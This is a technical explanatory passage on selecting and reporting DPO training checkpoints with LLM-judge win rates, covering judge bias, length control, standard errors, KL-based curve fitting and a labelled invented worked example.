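Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chat comparisons with human verdicts. They measured position bias as how far the share of comparisons won by the first response was from 50%. It ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen3 8B. Repeating the same question did not reveal this bias, since Qwen3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had test–retest reliability of at least 0.95 despite position biases above 10 points.

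A judge that does well on one task may do badly on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, which tests whether judges can identify objectively correct answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a position bias of only 4 points on MT-Bench. But on SummEval, a summarisation dataset, *BayesJudge* (2026) classed 908 of Haiku's comparisons as biased, and in 794 of these Haiku chose whichever summary came second. An evaluator should therefore test the judge on a sample of the run's own prompts, show it each pair of responses in both orders, and compare its verdicts with human ones.

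Raw agreement with those human verdicts can make a judge look better than it is. Norman and colleagues also computed Cohen's κ, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance and is 1 for perfect agreement. On MT-Bench, a judge that agreed with people about 85% of the time had a κ of only about 0.48.

Adding more prompts does not correct a judge's preferences. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) separates the sources of error in a safety benchmark scored by three judges. Differences between the judges' average scores accounted for 44% of the variance, and their disagreements on particular items accounted for another 17%. In the paper's safety and ideology applications, standard errors that ignored choices such as which judge to use were 53% to 70% too small.

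Much of this matters less for choosing a checkpoint, because a judge that scores every checkpoint equally low lowers the whole curve without moving its peak. A judge that favours earlier or later checkpoints can move the peak. You can test for this without generating new responses by sending the leading candidates' saved responses to a second judge from another company. If the two judges' scores peak at different checkpoints, the peak depends on the judge as well as the policy.

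### Controlling for length

Because responses lengthen during DPO, a judge that favors longer ones could make the peak appear later than it is. Norman and colleagues found almost no sign of this preference in 21 judges, with a correlation between verdict and length difference below 0.011 for every judge. But they used a single set of judging instructions, and the length gap between a late DPO checkpoint's responses and its comparator's may be larger than the gaps in MT-Bench.

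Length control can still reverse a ranking. In the AlpacaEval 2 results that Lee and colleagues compiled, one version of TR-DPO had a raw win rate of 47.2%, compared with 44.9% for ε-DPO. After length control, ε-DPO led 46.4% to 42.8%.

An evaluator can make a similar adjustment with a logistic regression on the saved verdicts:

probability that checkpoint k wins = σ( θ_k + φ · (length of its response − length of the comparator's) )

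The length-controlled win rate of checkpoint k is σ(θ_k), the predicted win rate when both responses are equally long. Controlling for length can remove real differences in quality, since a longer response may be better because it includes something useful. Plotting the raw and length-controlled win rates together shows whether the peak depends on the adjustment.

### How many prompts a win rate needs

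For wins and losses on n independent prompts, the standard error of a win rate p is

√( p(1 − p)/n )

Near 50%, the standard error √(p(1 − p)/n) is 3.1 percentage points for 256 prompts and 1.6 for 1,000. Reducing it to one point takes 2,500 prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, notes that this formula overestimates the error when scores can be fractions, as they are with ties and averaged orders. The sample standard deviation of the prompt scores, divided by √n, is correct with or without fractional scores.

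The formula understates the uncertainty if prompts come in groups, such as several turns of one conversation or one question in several languages. Miller found that accounting for groups tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. Two verdicts on the same pair in opposite orders also form a group, so they count as one observation.

As with KL, pairing two checkpoints' scores by prompt makes the comparison more precise. Miller gives the standard error of the difference as

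√( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 · SE_A · SE_B · correlation )

where the correlation is between the two checkpoints' scores across prompts. With 256 prompts and win rates near 50%, a comparison that ignores the pairing has a standard error of 4.4 points. At a correlation of 0.5, pairing reduces it to 3.1, which is as good as doubling the number of prompts. The reason is easy to see when there are only wins and losses. Unrelated results would differ on half the prompts, while results with a correlation of 0.5 differ on only a quarter, and prompts with the same result add no noise.

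A correlation of 0.5 is a reasonable starting guess. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that the paired standard error of a difference was usually close to the ordinary standard error of one model's score, which implies a correlation of about 0.5. The data all come from tests with correct answers, such as programming problems, so an evaluator should check the figure on judged win rates.

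Even two identical checkpoints will not have scores with a correlation near 1, because each samples its responses randomly. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts, and randomness in the responses accounts for two thirds of the variance in scores. Two checkpoints with the same chance of success on each prompt would then have a correlation of one third and a paired standard error of 3.6 points for 256 prompts.

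Extra responses per prompt help more with such comparisons than with a single win rate. In the same example, four responses per prompt halve the variance of one checkpoint's win rate. When two checkpoints have identical strengths, all the noise left in their difference after pairing comes from the responses, so four per prompt cut the variance of that difference to a quarter and its standard error from 3.6 points to 1.8. Wang found a similar pattern on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The smallest difference between two models he could call significant was 11 points without pairing and 8 with it. Averaging over many responses as well reduced it to between 2 and 4.

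Averaging over neighbouring checkpoints can have a similar effect. Wang compared two training runs from the same starting checkpoint on 500 software problems. With one answer per problem, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each problem's results over five consecutive checkpoints increased it to 3.5. In a DPO run, this could show whether win rate is higher in one part of the run than in another, but it can't help choose among the five checkpoints being averaged.

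Lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce noise. Miller shows that it can move variance from the responses to the prompts, where sampling more responses per prompt doesn't reduce it, and that it can also change the score itself.

All of these calculations need a table with one row per prompt and one column of scores per checkpoint, instead of a list of average win rates. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that works from this kind of table.

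### Fitting the curve

With several checkpoints measured, the evaluator can fit the formula that described the published curves reasonably well. With d for √KL,

gain over the reference = d · (a − b · log d)

At the reference model itself, d is zero and so is the gain. But the reference's raw win rate is not zero. It might be 25% against a strong comparator, or about 50% against its own saved responses. A fit to raw win rates therefore needs an offset w₀:

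win rate = w₀ + d · (a − b · log d)

This is an ordinary linear regression on d and d · log d, so you can run it in a spreadsheet. The fit should include step 0, with both terms set to zero.

To find the peak, set the slope of the curve to zero. The derivative of d · (a − b · log d) with respect to d is

a − b · log d − b

which is zero when log d = a/b − 1. The peak is therefore at

d = exp(a/b − 1), or KL = exp(2a/b − 2)

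and the gain there is b · d. This requires b to be positive. If the fitted b is zero or negative, the measured checkpoints show no peak.

The formula also means that the gain always returns to zero after the peak, at d = exp(a/b), where the KL is e² (about 7.4) times its value at the peak. This follows from the formula, not the data, so the curve is no guide to the gain at KLs beyond the last measured checkpoint.

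### A worked example

In an invented run, a = 12 and b = 4, measured in percentage points, and the reference wins 25% of its comparisons. The curve peaks at d = e² ≈ 7.4, where the KL is 54.6 nats and the gain is 29.6 points.

| KL in nats | d | Gain over the reference | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 18.5 | 43.5% |
| 16 | 4 | 25.8 | 50.8% |
| 36 | 6 | 29.0 | 54.0% |
| 64 | 8 | 29.5 | 54.5% |
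| 100 | 10 | 27.9 | 52.9% |

These are exact values from the formula. Real measurements on 256 prompts would scatter around them by about 3 points. The last three win rates differ by at most 1.6 points, about half a standard error, so any of them could come out highest. The evaluator could conclude that win rate rises steeply to about 16 nats and levels off somewhere before 36, but could not tell which checkpoint is best.

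Fitting a curve does not remove this uncertainty. If the win rates of the reference and the five checkpoints have independent errors of 3.1 points, the 95% confidence interval for the peak runs from about 29 to 104 nats, even though the formula is exactly right in this example. With 2,500 prompts, the interval narrows to 44 to 67 nats. The peak is hard to locate because the curve is flat near the top. Every KL between 31 and 88 nats gives a win rate within one point of the maximum.

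In a real run, the evaluator can estimate this interval by bootstrapping. Each repetition resamples the prompts with replacement, keeping all the checkpoints' scores for a prompt together, and refits the curve. After a thousand repetitions, the spread of the fitted peaks shows how uncertain the peak's location is.

Leaving out the offset w₀ would move the peak even without noise. Fitted to the raw win rates in the table without it, the formula peaks at 43 nats instead of 54.6 and misses the win rate at 4 nats by 5 points. Changing the formula moves the peak less. A quadratic in d with an offset, fitted to the same values and the reference, peaks at about 52 nats.

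Errors in KL matter much less. An error of 2 nats, about one standard error in the earlier example with 256 prompts, changes the win rate that the curve predicts by 0.6 points at 16 nats, 0.14 at 36 and 0.04 at 64, all small beside 3.1 points. The curve is steeper at the start, so the same error at 4 nats would change the prediction by 2 to 3 points, but log-ratios usually vary less when the policy has barely moved, which makes the KL error smaller there. Once KL is known to within a few nats, any remaining budget is better used to measure win rate.

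### The lowest KL within error of the best

When several checkpoints are too close to separate, a sensible rule is to choose the one with the lowest KL among those whose win rates are within one standard error of the highest. The standard error should be the paired one for the difference between each checkpoint and the one with the highest win rate.

In the example, the checkpoint at 64 nats has the highest win rate, and the paired standard error is 3.1 points. The checkpoint at 36 nats qualifies because its win rate is only 0.5 points lower, while the one at 16 nats is 3.6 points lower and does not. The rule therefore selects the checkpoint at 36 nats, which has 28 nats less divergence than the one with the highest win rate.

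The main argument for the rule is that win rate measures only what the judge detects on the selection prompts. Training may also have changed factual accuracy, refusals or behaviour on unusual requests. A policy that has moved less has generally had less opportunity to change in unmeasured ways, so there is little reason to accept the risk of an extra 28 nats if they bring no detectable benefit. The rule also tends to select earlier checkpoints, so a repeat run could stop sooner.

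But the checkpoint with the highest measured win rate is still the best guess at the best one, and always choosing an earlier checkpoint lowers the win rate on average. KL is also an imperfect measure of risk. A rare but serious behaviour can add almost nothing to it, and some of the movement may be what the training was meant to produce. If developers are using DPO to stop a model from giving dangerous instructions, the checkpoint that has moved least may still give them. In that case, they should measure the behaviour directly and rule out checkpoints that fail before applying the rule to the rest.

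The rule's result also depends on noise. With 64 prompts instead of 256, the paired standard error would be 6.2 points, and the checkpoint at 16 nats would qualify despite being 3.6 points worse. Using fewer prompts would thus lead to a lower-KL choice for no good reason. A developer could avoid this by setting a tolerance in advance, such as giving up at most 2 points of win rate for a lower KL, and then using enough prompts to make the standard error smaller than that. At a correlation of 0.5, a paired standard error of one point takes 2,500 prompts. Showing that two checkpoints one point apart differ would take about 10,000, because the difference has to be roughly twice its standard error.

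### Reporting the result on fresh prompts

The highest of many noisy win rates is usually too high, because the winning checkpoint tends to be one whose error was in its favor. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and each win rate has an independent error of 3.1 points. On average, the highest will be 4.8 points above the true value. If the checkpoints share prompts and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the average excess is 3.4 points, because error common to all ten does not affect which one wins. Either excess could look like a real improvement from a new training method.

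Messing discusses the same problem on public leaderboards, where a developer can test several versions of a model and publish only the best score. He estimates that averaging over well-chosen judges and prompt wordings would reduce the room for this gaming by about 43%. Choosing a checkpoint by the rule above instead of taking the highest score also reduces the excess, but does not eliminate it.

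The remedy is to measure the chosen checkpoint again on the prompts set aside for the final test, with new responses, and report that win rate. With 1,000 prompts, its standard error is about 1.6 points. The reference model should answer the same prompts so that the gain is a paired difference. If a disappointing result leads the developer to choose another checkpoint, the test prompts have been used for selection, and the next final figure needs a new set.
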